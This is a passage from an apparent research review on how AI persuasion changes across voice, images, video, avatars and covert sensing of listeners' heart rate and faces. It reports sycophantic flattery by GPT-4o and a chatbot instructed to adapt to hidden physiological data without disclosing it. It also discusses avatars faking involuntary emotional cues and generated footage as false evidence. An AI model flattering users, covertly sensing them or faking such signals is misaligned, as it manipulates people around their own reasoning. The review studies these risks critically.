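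| Conversations with flattery or excessive accommodation | 87% | 98% | 87% |

All three kinds of conversation changed opinions, including the one in which the model had no position to defend. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o leans towards the feminist position by default and argues better for positions it leans towards. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that good and widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find. Either way, a voice assistant can change a person's opinion although nobody set out to change it. This is persuasion in the broad sense, and it may have been rational persuasion if the arguments were sound.

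When the model had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with users' reasons 92% of the time if they already agreed, but only 25% of the time if they disagreed. It also hedged more and changed the subject more often. In the opposite condition, it engaged with 83% of the users who disagreed. The model was therefore most evasive where it was least persuasive. But the researchers did not vary evasiveness independently, so they can't say that it caused the weaker effect.

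The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for sycophancy in the transcripts, meaning praising the user, agreeing too readily, or softening a disagreement until it no longer challenged the user's view. Users who received this treatment felt that the model was more aligned with them, enjoyed the conversation more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not change measurably more than other users' opinions.

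This result is weaker evidence against an effect of flattery than it first appears. If the three groups were about equal in size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations lacked flattery. The estimated link with opinion change was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the whole shift in the "too far" group. The judge also worked from transcripts, so it could detect compliments but not a warm or admiring tone, and the study therefore shows little about vocal flattery.

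A more useful finding is that participants rated the three kinds of conversation as about equally persuasive, although one had moved their opinions more than twice as far as the others. People are evidently poor judges of how much a voice has influenced them. This is another reason to be cautious about the experiments by Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, who asked people how persuaded they felt after hearing or reading a speaker.

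Frantzi and colleagues did not include a group that typed to the same model, so they can't say whether voice made GPT-4o more or less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on British adults, which allows a rough comparison. Their figures imply that typed conversations moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The largest spoken effect in Frantzi and colleagues' study was 0.96 on a scale ten points long, equivalent to 9.6 points out of 100. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the typed conversations were meant to persuade while the spoken model only had a position to maintain, and the topics and control groups also differed.

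A smaller experiment did include both speech and text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know when people change their minds during a conversation. They had GPT-5 argue against each person's initial opinion on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked for a new rating from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Many people barely changed their ratings, while others changed them a lot early on and then partly reversed the change.

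In the audio version, 24 people spoke with the model and heard its answers in a synthetic voice. Their opinions moved further in the model's direction than those of a control group who discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p = 0.002). A group of 32 who typed about the same kind of statement also moved further than the control group (p < 0.001). These p-values don't show whether voice or text was more persuasive, because they also depend on the number of people and how much their answers vary. Both tests compare a group with the control group, which had only nine members if the 171 people in the analysis include it. With so few people, only a very large difference between voice and text would have been detectable.

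The audio version also differed from ordinary spoken conversation. Participants could read a transcript as they listened, and no clip lasted more than 30 seconds. If they also rated their opinion after each message, as people normally did in this study, they had a regular pause to think. Listeners ordinarily have less chance to reread and reflect than readers do, but this design restored much of that chance. The result shows that GPT-5 can persuade people when its words are spoken, which is useful to know but unsurprising.

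### The same message heard or read

Consumer researchers have made closer comparisons, though usually with short or scripted messages. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) shows the clearest advantage for voice. In five experiments with 6,103 adults, people were more likely to follow a recommendation when they heard it than when they read it. This held whether the voice was human or automated, and whether the choices were hypothetical or had real consequences.

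The sound of a voice seems to explain little of why people follow spoken recommendations more often than written ones. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) describes a version of the experiment in which the recommendation appeared on a screen one word at a time, and each word vanished shortly afterwards. People followed this disappearing text as often as they followed the audio. The researchers concluded that a message that disappears creates urgency, which people resolve by acting on the message. *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019) reports an earlier experiment on 724 people, in which spoken recommendations were more effective than handwritten ones even though the speaker seemed less human than the writer.

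This matters for manipulation because the urgency comes from the medium rather than from the choice itself. A person deciding whether to move their savings has as much time after hearing the advice as after reading it, but may feel more pressure to decide. However, the effect was small, the products included brownies, blenders and beer, and people chose almost immediately. Levav expects the influence to weaken over time, and the experiments do not show whether it would persist with a longer message or a more important decision.

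In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans a system that looked like a chatbot but gave scripted answers to twenty set questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Half the conditions presented the answers only as text. In the other half, a synthetic female voice also read the on-screen text aloud. People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate.

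The voice gave people no additional evidence of accuracy, since the answers were identical. This fits the concern that a synthetic voice can lend unearned credibility to whatever it reads. But people who heard the voice did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall or see less risk in relying on it, and they were no less willing to check its answers elsewhere. The effect on perceived accuracy was weaker for medications and careers than for health. Someone who thinks an answer is probably right but still intends to check it keeps most of their protection, although people who say they will check may not do so.

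By contrast, an experiment by Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), reported in *Is voice really persuasive?*, suggested that text could persuade more than voice. They asked 450 people in the Netherlands to get a pasta recipe from an assistant whose list of eleven ingredients included five branded ones. The assistant communicated by text, by voice, or by voice with an on-screen transcript. The researchers expected the voice to seem more human, but participants rated the text version 4.20 out of 7 for human-likeness, compared with 3.84 for voice with a transcript and 3.59 for voice alone. People who found the assistant more human-like also tended to like the brands more and be more willing to buy them.

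The most likely reason is the quality of the voice. The researchers used "Xander", a synthetic male voice available in the Chrome browser in 2020. Readers could imagine any kind of writer behind the text, while the voice constantly reminded listeners that they were talking to a machine. The later camera experiment by Voorveld and colleagues supports this explanation, because a voice that stressed words better improved people's opinion of a brand more than text did. They propose that synthetic speech must reach a certain quality to seem more human than text. Voices in current systems are far better than Xander, so the Dutch finding on human-likeness probably no longer applies to them.

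Ischen and colleagues also expected that talking to the assistant would take more mental effort and so leave people less able to notice the advertising. Effort was slightly higher with voice (3.49 out of 7, against 3.11 for text), but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant in the main comparison. Contrary to expectations, people who reported more effort were more likely to recognise that the assistant was trying to sell them something. Concentrating on the conversation may have made them more alert to its content. Through effort and recognition, voice changed brand attitudes by about a hundredth of a point, too little to matter in practice.

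Differences between the groups are another reason to give this experiment limited weight. Ischen and colleagues excluded several hundred people who failed attention checks, could not recall the recommendation or had no working audio. This left 203 people in the text group but only 113 in the voice-only group, which suggests that more people dropped out of the voice conditions. The remaining groups also differed in how familiar they were with virtual assistants. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis, but no adjustment can fully restore the balance that random assignment would have provided.

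A more recent trial, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), has a design that could show whether a modern system persuades more by voice than by text. People talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. But the trial measured whether they preferred to turn to an AI system or a human for emotional support, not whether ChatGPT changed their minds about something it argued for. Frantzi and colleagues still describe the evidence comparing spoken with text-based AI persuasion as sparse.

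### Why voice could help or hinder persuasion

The results may be mixed because a voice has several effects that partly cancel out. One is social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than reading output. A good voice probably strengthens this feeling, as Cohn and colleagues found, but it is less clear that the feeling changes opinions. Spoken recommendations persuaded people more than handwritten ones even though they seemed less human, and the flattery in the feminism conversations improved people's experience without measurably changing their views.

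*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also casts doubt on social presence as a route to persuasion. It reports that an AI assistant became less persuasive when it used either a warmer style or advice fitted to the user's situation, and was only as persuasive as the neutral version when it used both. Warmth in a voice is harder to notice than warmth in wording and may therefore arouse less suspicion. Still, the argument that voice must be more persuasive because it feels more personal requires evidence that feeling personal makes a message more persuasive.

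Listeners also find it harder than readers to go back and check a claim, which should make good arguments less persuasive by voice and bad arguments more persuasive. An average could hide this. In an invented example, a strong argument moves people 10 points in text and 7 by voice, while a weak argument moves them 2 points in text and 5 by voice. The average is 6 points for both text and voice, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that voice makes no difference, even though it made the weak argument more than twice as effective. That increase matters for manipulation because a system that works around people's reasoning has most to gain where its arguments are poor. It is uncertain whether voice has this effect in practice, since even very fast speech did not reliably help weak arguments in the experiments by Guyer and colleagues.

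The main disadvantage of voice is that it delivers information slowly. The conversations about feminism averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute. A typical adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and could read the transcript in about five and a half minutes. Spoken answers also have to be short, or they turn into lectures. At 90 words each, GPT-4o's replies had little room for a statistic, its source and an answer to an objection. A typed reply can include all three and leave the details on the screen.

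The slowness of speech should matter a good deal for opinions, given the evidence from text that models persuade largely by supplying facts. How much it matters also depends on what researchers hold constant. If people spend ten minutes in each condition, readers can take in far more arguments than listeners. If both groups receive the same 900 words, listeners spend longer on them and may get more emphasis and feeling from the delivery. Voice could therefore be less persuasive than text when time is equal but more persuasive when the wording is, and both results would be valid. Outside the laboratory, people also use voice while driving or cooking, when they might otherwise get no argument at all.

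Giving fewer facts may matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared fifteen combinations of AI models and conversation styles, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Instructing a model to provide information about an issue raised support for a petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but was about equally effective at getting people to sign it. In a second experiment, the information-based approach was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. An AI that asks for a signature or donation during a call may therefore be almost as effective as one that asks in writing. The recommendations that worked better aloud than in print were also requests for an immediate choice.

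## Pictures, video and animated faces

An AI system that can generate images can put a picture beside its advice, play a clip, or speak through an animated face. In the savings example, a picture of a queue outside the bank looks like proof that other customers are worried. A video of a guard turning a customer away looks like footage of a real event, and it holds the viewer's attention while it plays. An avatar that keeps its eyes on the user and frowns at her answers can make her feel that someone is listening to her, even though it doesn't prove anything.

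Pictures, video and animated faces could each bypass reasoning in a different way. A viewer may treat a generated picture as evidence, respond to the distress in a clip before asking whether the clip is relevant, or agree with an avatar because disagreeing feels rude.

### Still pictures

A picture can make a claim seem truer without providing any evidence for it. In 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people trivia statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". People were more likely to judge a statement true when a related photograph appeared beside it, such as one of macadamia nuts, which doesn't show whether the two plants are related. The usual explanation is that a picture makes a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. An image generator can supply such a picture for almost any claim, including one about an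 event that never happened.

Pictures are also more specific than words. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which presents film clips for research on moral judgement, notes that readers have to fill in what a written description leaves out, whereas images and video supply concrete details. A reader who learns that "some branches have closed" can imagine a minor reorganisation. A generated picture of a pensioner crying outside a closed branch rules out that interpretation, and whoever generated it chose those details.

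An emotional picture may not get people to act. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, tested AI-generated pictures in a charity appeal with 344 people. One group first saw a happy picture related to the cause, another saw a distressing one, and a third saw none. Everyone then chatted with an agent that used either optimistic or pessimistic language to ask for donations to an animal welfare charity, and decided how much to give in a fictional donation.

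The people who saw no picture gave the most and felt the most empathy. The pictures didn't affect how much people trusted the agent. Optimistic language increased trust but not donations. The result for pictures is surprising because earlier research that Genç and colleagues review found that distressing images increased charitable giving.

One possible explanation is that people saw the picture before the conversation, so they had time to recognise a familiar fundraising tactic and discount it, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. People who saw no picture may also have imagined the animals. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and it used pretend money, which is a weak measure of generosity. A picture that an agent produced during a conversation, in response to what the user had just said, might have a different effect.

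The commercial evidence doesn't isolate the effect of pictures either. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a field experiment by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral in which people made advertisements with AI agents that supplied both text and images. Ju and Aral reported that these teams wrote better copy than pairs of humans, while the human pairs produced better images. The two groups' advertisements performed about equally well online. A reader who clicked on one could have been responding to the words, the picture or both.

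Researchers are also collecting data that could help a system match pictures to viewers. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines images with ratings of how persuasive people found them and information about the raters. A developer could use such data to predict which picture would appeal to an anxious viewer and which to a sceptical one. But the ratings don't measure whether the images changed anyone's mind, and participants in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of how much a conversation had influenced them. *MMPersuade* (2025) is much larger, with more than 62,000 images and 4,700 videos, but it was designed to test whether visual persuasion works on AI models, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

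### Recorded video

The best evidence on video comes from ordinary footage. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 professionally produced political advertisements, and the second used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of three or four messages, they randomly assigned each person to watch the video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcripts reproduced the speech exactly and described the important visual details, so both versions contained nearly the same information.

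People then answered two main questions on five-point scales. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, one question asked whether he had actually said that public colleges should be free. The other asked whether public colleges should be free. The table shows how much higher the answers were after video than after the transcript, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
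|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Video raised belief by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and agreement by about a tenth, assuming a plausible standard deviation of 1.3 points. Across all 72 messages, the largest estimated advantage of video for agreement was smaller than the smallest one for belief. The pattern varied little with age, party or political knowledge.

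The two effects differ because footage of Sanders is good evidence that he said something but no evidence that he was right. A viewer can believe the footage and still oppose free college. David Rand, one of the researchers, made the same point in MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, saying that viewers of a stain-remover commercial may believe that the stain disappeared without wanting to buy the product. Wittenberg and colleagues also suggest that video may feel more believable than text because it is easier to process, and that believing an event happened does little to change opinions on polarised issues.

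Video's advantage over text was minimal in absolute terms, but the written messages didn't persuade much either. Compared with receiving nothing, reading the transcript of a political advertisement raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations. Watching the video added another 0.08, making video roughly twice as persuasive as text. For the Covid-19 clips, the transcript raised agreement by 0.14 and video added another 0.11. Because the video and transcript contained the same information, Wittenberg and colleagues attribute as much as half of video's persuasive effect to something else, such as emotion or visual cues. They can't say which feature of the videos was responsible.

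It is reasonable to believe real footage more than a transcript, because a transcript is easier to invent. Video generators remove much of that justification, but viewers may keep trusting video more. This could matter more for personal decisions than for policy opinions. Someone's view on college fees depends very little on whether Sanders made a particular speech, but their decision to move savings may depend almost entirely on whether a bank is turning customers away, so believing a fake video of that could lead fairly directly to action. Wittenberg and colleagues found a small effect on attitudes, but they used authentic clips and didn't test decisions of this kind, so their result offers limited reassurance about fabricated events.

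Their experiments also removed one of video's possible advantages, its ability to attract attention. Participants had to show that they could watch and hear a test clip, and then they received each message whether or not it interested them. On a phone, a video may stop someone who would have scrolled past a paragraph. Rand notes that video could reach more people this way without being more persuasive to those who pay attention. Chloe Wittenberg's later research, described in MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, examined video's ability to capture and hold attention.

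In health programmes, video has sometimes worked better than text. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a trial of advice on preventing obesity among Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, people who received the video version had a lower body mass index and a lower energy intake, while those who received the text version had only a lower energy intake. The two versions may barely have differed from each other, which weakens the evidence for video. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review, describes mixed results for storytelling in such videos and suggests that reading may sometimes work better because readers have to imagine the scene.

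### The speaker's appearance

When people can see a speaker, they can judge the speaker as well as the argument. The original evidence is thin for the popular story that radio listeners thought Richard Nixon had won his 1960 debate with John F. Kennedy, while television viewers thought Kennedy had. According to *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?*, James Druckman later tested the idea in an experiment and found that people who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who only listened. The article also reviews research in which voters inferred competence from faces, and these inferences predicted election results.

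*More than scientists* examined why some climate change videos motivated viewers more than others. Characteristics of the messenger accounted for more than 21% of the variation in how motivated a viewer felt from one video to another. Older, attractive men filmed in natural surroundings did best. Measures of wording, such as the length of the message and its focus on the future, accounted for only 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to the relative importance of appearance and argument, because counting words is a crude way to measure an argument. The messengers also differed in many ways at once, and the study did not randomize their age or looks.

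Generating a speaker, instead of filming a real scientist, lets a company choose the speaker's age and face and test alternatives on its audience. The generated face may easily seem trustworthy, although it has no reputation to justify that trust. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could not reliably tell AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones, and rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy (4.82 against 4.48 on a 7-point scale).

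### Gaze, mimicry and resemblance

An animated face can also appear to look at two listeners at once, which a human speaker can't do. In virtual reality, software can show each listener a different version of the speaker, so that each believes the speaker is looking only at them. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a presenter who read a persuasive passage to pairs of listeners. Women agreed with the passage more when the presenter appeared to look at them constantly, but the study did not establish the same effect in men.

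More eye contact doesn't always help a persuader. In two experiments published in 2013, Frances Chen and colleagues had people watch videos of speakers arguing about controversial issues. Viewers who disagreed with a speaker changed their minds less if they looked more at the speaker's eyes. In the second experiment, viewers told to look at the eyes were less persuaded than those told to look at the mouth. A steady gaze from someone you disagree with may feel like an attempt to dominate. An avatar designed to stare at its users could therefore be less persuasive.

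Mimicry has attracted more interest because people rarely notice it. In conversation, people tend to copy each other's posture and gestures, and many psychologists think that this builds rapport. *Digital Chameleons* (2005), by Bailenson and Nick Yee, tested mimicry by an animated character. Students in virtual-reality headsets watched the character argue that students should have to carry identity cards at all times. For half of them, the character repeated the student's own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it replayed someone else's movements. The character was more persuasive and better liked when it copied the student, and few students realised that it was copying them.

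Later work suggests that this result isn't dependable. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) had 50 people talk with virtual characters that either copied their head and upper-body movements or didn't. People felt somewhat more rapport with the characters that copied them. Hale and Hamilton then registered their predictions and analysis for a second study, with 40 people, and found no effect of mimicry on rapport or trust. If the earlier result were dependable, it would be a very clear case of influence that bypasses reason, because a delayed copy of the listener's own nods has no bearing on identity cards, and a listener who doesn't notice the copying can't discount it.

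Hale and Hamilton measured how people felt about the characters rather than whether they accepted an argument, so their work did not repeat the identity-card experiment. Both of their studies were also small. But mimicry is supposed to persuade by creating rapport. If copying someone's movements doesn't reliably create rapport, there is less reason to expect it to change opinions, and Bailenson and Yee may have overestimated its persuasive effect.

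The evidence on resemblance is somewhat stronger. Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues (2008) digitally blended part of each voter's face into a photograph of a candidate. The candidate remained recognisable, and voters did not notice their own features. Shortly before the 2006 election for governor of Florida, people in a national sample preferred whichever of two unfamiliar candidates had some of their own features. Before the 2004 presidential election, blending a voter's face with George W. Bush's or John Kerry's swayed independents and people with weak party loyalties, but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered much more than resemblance, which made a difference mainly for unfamiliar candidates.

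An AI avatar is usually unfamiliar at first, and it has no party or voting record for people to weigh against its face. Anyone who had a user's photograph could give an avatar some of that user's features. But the resemblance probably has to be too slight for people to notice. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people found avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. Bailenson and Iyengar's participants also judged still photographs, so the findings may not apply to a blended face that moves and talks.

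### The feeling of being heard

An animated face that nods, waits and responds to what the user says can make the user feel heard. Many canvassers and researchers believe that good listening makes people easier to persuade, because it makes them less defensive and improves their opinion of the listener. If so, an avatar that simulated attention could gain influence without offering better reasons.

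*Listen for a change?* reports a large field experiment on this idea. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The researchers independently varied whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised careful, non-judgmental listening. They measured people's views straight after the conversation and again five weeks later.

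The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the changes lasted. As supporters of listening expect, people thought better of an attentive canvasser and thought more about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive when the canvasser did not listen especially well. This matches what Frantzi and colleagues found for flattery.

In four experiments, three of them with live conversations, *Listening to understand* found that listening well to people can by itself make their attitudes less extreme. This is compatible with the canvassing result, because people who feel safe may soften their own position while they explain it without becoming more receptive to somebody else's story. A persuader usually wants to move people in a particular direction, so the canvassing experiment is the better guide to persuasion. Its canvassers were human, though, and people may react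 differently to a machine's attention, which requires no effort from the machine.

### When the words, voice and face disagree

People combine what they hear with what they see, even when they try not to. In 2000, Beatrice de Gelder and Jean Vroomen showed people faces that ranged from happy to sad while a voice spoke in a happy or sad tone. The voice changed how people classified the face, even though they had been told to ignore it. The face also influenced how people judged the voice. A frightened voice could therefore make an avatar's neutral face look worried, and a calm face could make the voice sound less frightened.

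Words, voice and face don't contribute to a message in a fixed ratio. Many communication courses teach that 7% of a message lies in the words, 38% in the voice and 55% in the face. These figures come from experiments that Albert Mehrabian and colleagues ran in the 1960s on how people judge a speaker's feelings from single words, and they don't apply to arguments.

A language model can choose an AI avatar's expressions. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the last line of 18 short scenes and asked it to specify the speaker's facial movements, gaze, head movements and tone. The model chose behaviour that conflicted with the words in 4 scenes when it had only the line itself, and in 16 when it also had the preceding dialogue and a description of the situation. For example, when a performer who had just received a standing ovation was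 told that the show had been "a complete disaster", the model made the line a deadpan joke.

Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella then animated some of these choices and showed 49 people pairs of videos. The words were identical within each pair. When the words were positive, 43 people thought the speaker with the positive expression had the more positive attitude. When a mother criticised her son's grades, 46 chose the version in which she looked warm.

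A second group of 39 people rated each video separately, including how positive the words themselves were. They scored the mother's criticism 2.36 out of 5 for positivity when she looked disapproving and 3.05 when she looked warm. The warm expression changed how people understood the words as well as how they judged the speaker. An avatar that smiled while saying "You could lose all of this money" might therefore weaken the warning, even though a transcript would include it in full. The experiment didn't test decisions, so it can't show how many people would invest after such a warning.

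Some of Claude's choices imitated emotion that a speaker is trying to hide. People generally find such signs convincing because they seem involuntary. A person who says she is fine while her eyes fill with tears has probably revealed how she really feels. Given the full context, Claude chose this kind of conflict in all six scenes that called for it, often with averted eyes or an expression it described as suppressed. This is useful for training therapists, one of the purposes Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella have in mind. In a sales conversation, though, an avatar that seemed to be holding back worry would be faking a signal that people trust because it is hard to produce on purpose.

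Accidental mismatches between voice and face tend to make avatars less convincing. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people animated children expressing joy, sadness and anger. Half heard the children speak in a synthetic voice that sounded like a young woman's, and half watched without sound. Those who watched without sound found the faces more realistic but were much worse at recognising anger, which suggests that the voice carried information the face did not.

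*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on uncanny characters and trust, describes an experiment in which 107 people watched a virtual speaker make a persuasive case. They found the speaker most credible when a human-like face had a human voice, and less credible when the same face had an artificial voice. Poor synchronisation may therefore have protected people by making earlier avatars unpleasant to watch, and that protection weakens as voices and faces match better.

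### Language models that speak through avatars

The most informative experiment on current avatars is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), in which 576 Americans chose between products with more and less packaging before and after a conversation about sustainability. Four groups spoke with an avatar for at least five minutes. The avatar was a beluga whale, an unnamed woman, or a simulated version of the activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. All five systems had the same facts about packaging.

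| Group | Rise in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Adjusted difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |

Even people who had no conversation chose more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because they had worked out what the task was about. Every avatar produced a larger increase than this, but the text chatbot did not. The fairest comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the chatbot, since both had a neutral personality and similar instructions. The avatar's advantage was 0.40 of a product (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67).

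The face may not have caused this result, because people who met the avatar also heard a synthetic voice and spoke aloud, whereas people who used the chatbot read and typed. A group that heard the same voice with no face would have helped to separate these effects. Perceived credibility doesn't explain the general advantage either, because people rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible (4.69 out of 7).

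The effect also appeared only in an easy choice between two products that cost the same, and nobody bought either one. No avatar increased the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information or their support for climate policies. In the earlier shopping experiments, spoken recommendations also had the clearest advantage when people chose between products immediately. Talking to an avatar may make a recent suggestion more prominent, or make people want to please the avatar, without giving them a reason that would still persuade them in a more expensive decision.

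The whale was the only avatar that improved general environmental attitudes compared with the control group. About two months later, when 287 people returned, its group was also the only one that still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. But the whale was not clearly better than the other avatars at that point (p = 0.056). Some people had also had a second conversation in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months.

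Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn suggest that people remembered an animal affected by the problem. The whale spoke of its home and its pod, and 22 of the 97 people who met it mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their comments. One described feeling more empathy for belugas. Sadness may be particularly effective in animal characters. *Designing Persuasive Interactions with Pet-Type Virtual Agents* cites earlier work in which a four-legged virtual agent got people to comply by looking sad, but people often misread its happiness and anger.

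Concern for real belugas is a relevant reason to care about the Arctic, and nobody would mistake a talking whale for a witness. Using an AI-generated flood victim who describes losing her house would be harder to defend. She could arouse the same sympathy, but viewers might also take her story as evidence that the flood and her loss really happened.

A smaller experiment found no clear benefit from adding a face. Albrecht and colleagues had 92 people talk with an AI system for about seven minutes. Three groups talked to a simulation of their future selves by text, by voice or through a photorealistic avatar with an aged version of their own face. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three simulations made people feel more connected to their future than the control did, and the three did not differ significantly.

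The avatar made the future self most vivid, with an adjusted gain of 1.08, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. If the four groups were about equal, each had only 23 people, and a comparison between two of them would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Most effects of delivery are smaller than that, so Albrecht and colleagues' result can't rule out a worthwhile advantage for the avatar. The format did seem to affect what people talked about, with text conversations mostly about careers and voice and avatar conversations more reflective about people's lives. The more reflective conversations might be more useful to someone who wanted to influence a person.

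Other research has mostly measured people's impressions. *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (2026) cites work in which human-like avatars made virtual shopping feel warmer and more trustworthy. That doesn't show that customers bought anything they would otherwise have refused. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people who watched videos of a medical avatar trusted it less when they imagined being the patient than when they imagined being a patient's relative. The study also cites a review of 31 experiments, of which only six included voice and none combined an avatar with a language model that could look up information.

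Experiments on avatars are harder to control now that language models run the avatars. In older studies, researchers scripted each smile and nod. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) point out that researchers can now influence an agent's behaviour only indirectly, through its training, its instructions and the information they give it. Two people in the same experimental group may therefore meet avatars that say different things with different expressions. This makes the effect of a gaze or a frown hard to isolate, and a result for one avatar may not hold for another.

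Adding a face also doesn't help speech deliver information faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than elite debaters did when the systems could send almost instant replies averaging 294 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to about 51 words per reply, with a typical wait of 92 seconds, its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 percentage points and it did no better than coached debaters. An avatar can talk much faster than the restricted system, but its replies have to be closer to 51 words than to 294. A short reply leaves out little that matters when someone is choosing between two bars of soap, but on a disputed policy the avatar's face and voice would have to make up for many missing facts.

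## Reading the listener's voice, face and body

A conversation also gives an AI system information about the listener. Her voice may tighten at the mention of fees, a camera may catch a frown, and a watch or headset can record her heart rate. A system with access to these signals could adjust its delivery from one sentence to the next, much as a salesperson does. But a customer knows that the salesperson can see her face, whereas someone talking to an app may not know what it records.

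Sensing can be used to help a listener or to manipulate them. When an assistant detects confusion, it can slow down to help the listener reason, or take advantage of the confusion by pressing for a decision.

### The sensing loop

Adaptation of this kind runs in a loop. In the savings example, it might go like this:

| Step | Savings example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor records the listener | A microphone and camera capture her reaction to the advice | Noise, poor light or a loose headset distorts the recording |
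| Software extracts features | Her pitch has risen and her brows have drawn together | An average over several seconds hides a brief reaction |
| A model guesses her state | It labels her "anxious" | She is concentrating, or annoyed about something else |
| The reply changes | The assistant stops asking questions and speaks more firmly | The model ignores the label or chooses an unsuitable tone |
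| The system reads her again | Her pitch falls, so the assistant keeps its new tone | She has stopped listening, and the system treats this as agreement |

Errors accumulate across the steps. If each of the first four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 41% of the time. The last step can correct a mistake, because the system can try something else if its reply makes the listener tense. But it can also reinforce a mistake if, for example, the system wrongly labels a listener angry and replies in a soothing tone, which the listener may find patronising and become angry about.

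Some systems have no separate step for guessing how the listener feels. A speech-to-speech model can turn the sound of a voice into a reply without producing a label such as "anxious", so an auditor who searched its logs for emotional profiling might find nothing.

### An experiment with hidden heart-rate data

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a loop based on heart rate and pupil size. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras, so the equipment felt the same whether or not the data reached the chatbot. Each person chose four topics they had a clear opinion on and discussed each one for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences.

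The software measured how much a person's heart rate and pupil diameter varied between the arrival of the chatbot's message and the end of their spoken answer. In two of the four conversations, it passed these figures to the chatbot along with the person's resting averages. The chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the experimenters told them about the sensing, and one of each afterwards.

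| Outcome | Sensing off | Sensing on |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before disclosure (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot | 12 of 46 conversations (26%) | 25 of 47 conversations (53%) |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot | 6 conversations | 6 conversations |
| Average share of replies with a question mark | 92% | 68% |

Before disclosure, sensing raised perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, it moved opinions an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). The opinion results are more informative, because people are poor judges of how much a conversation has influenced them. But they include conversations after disclosure, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

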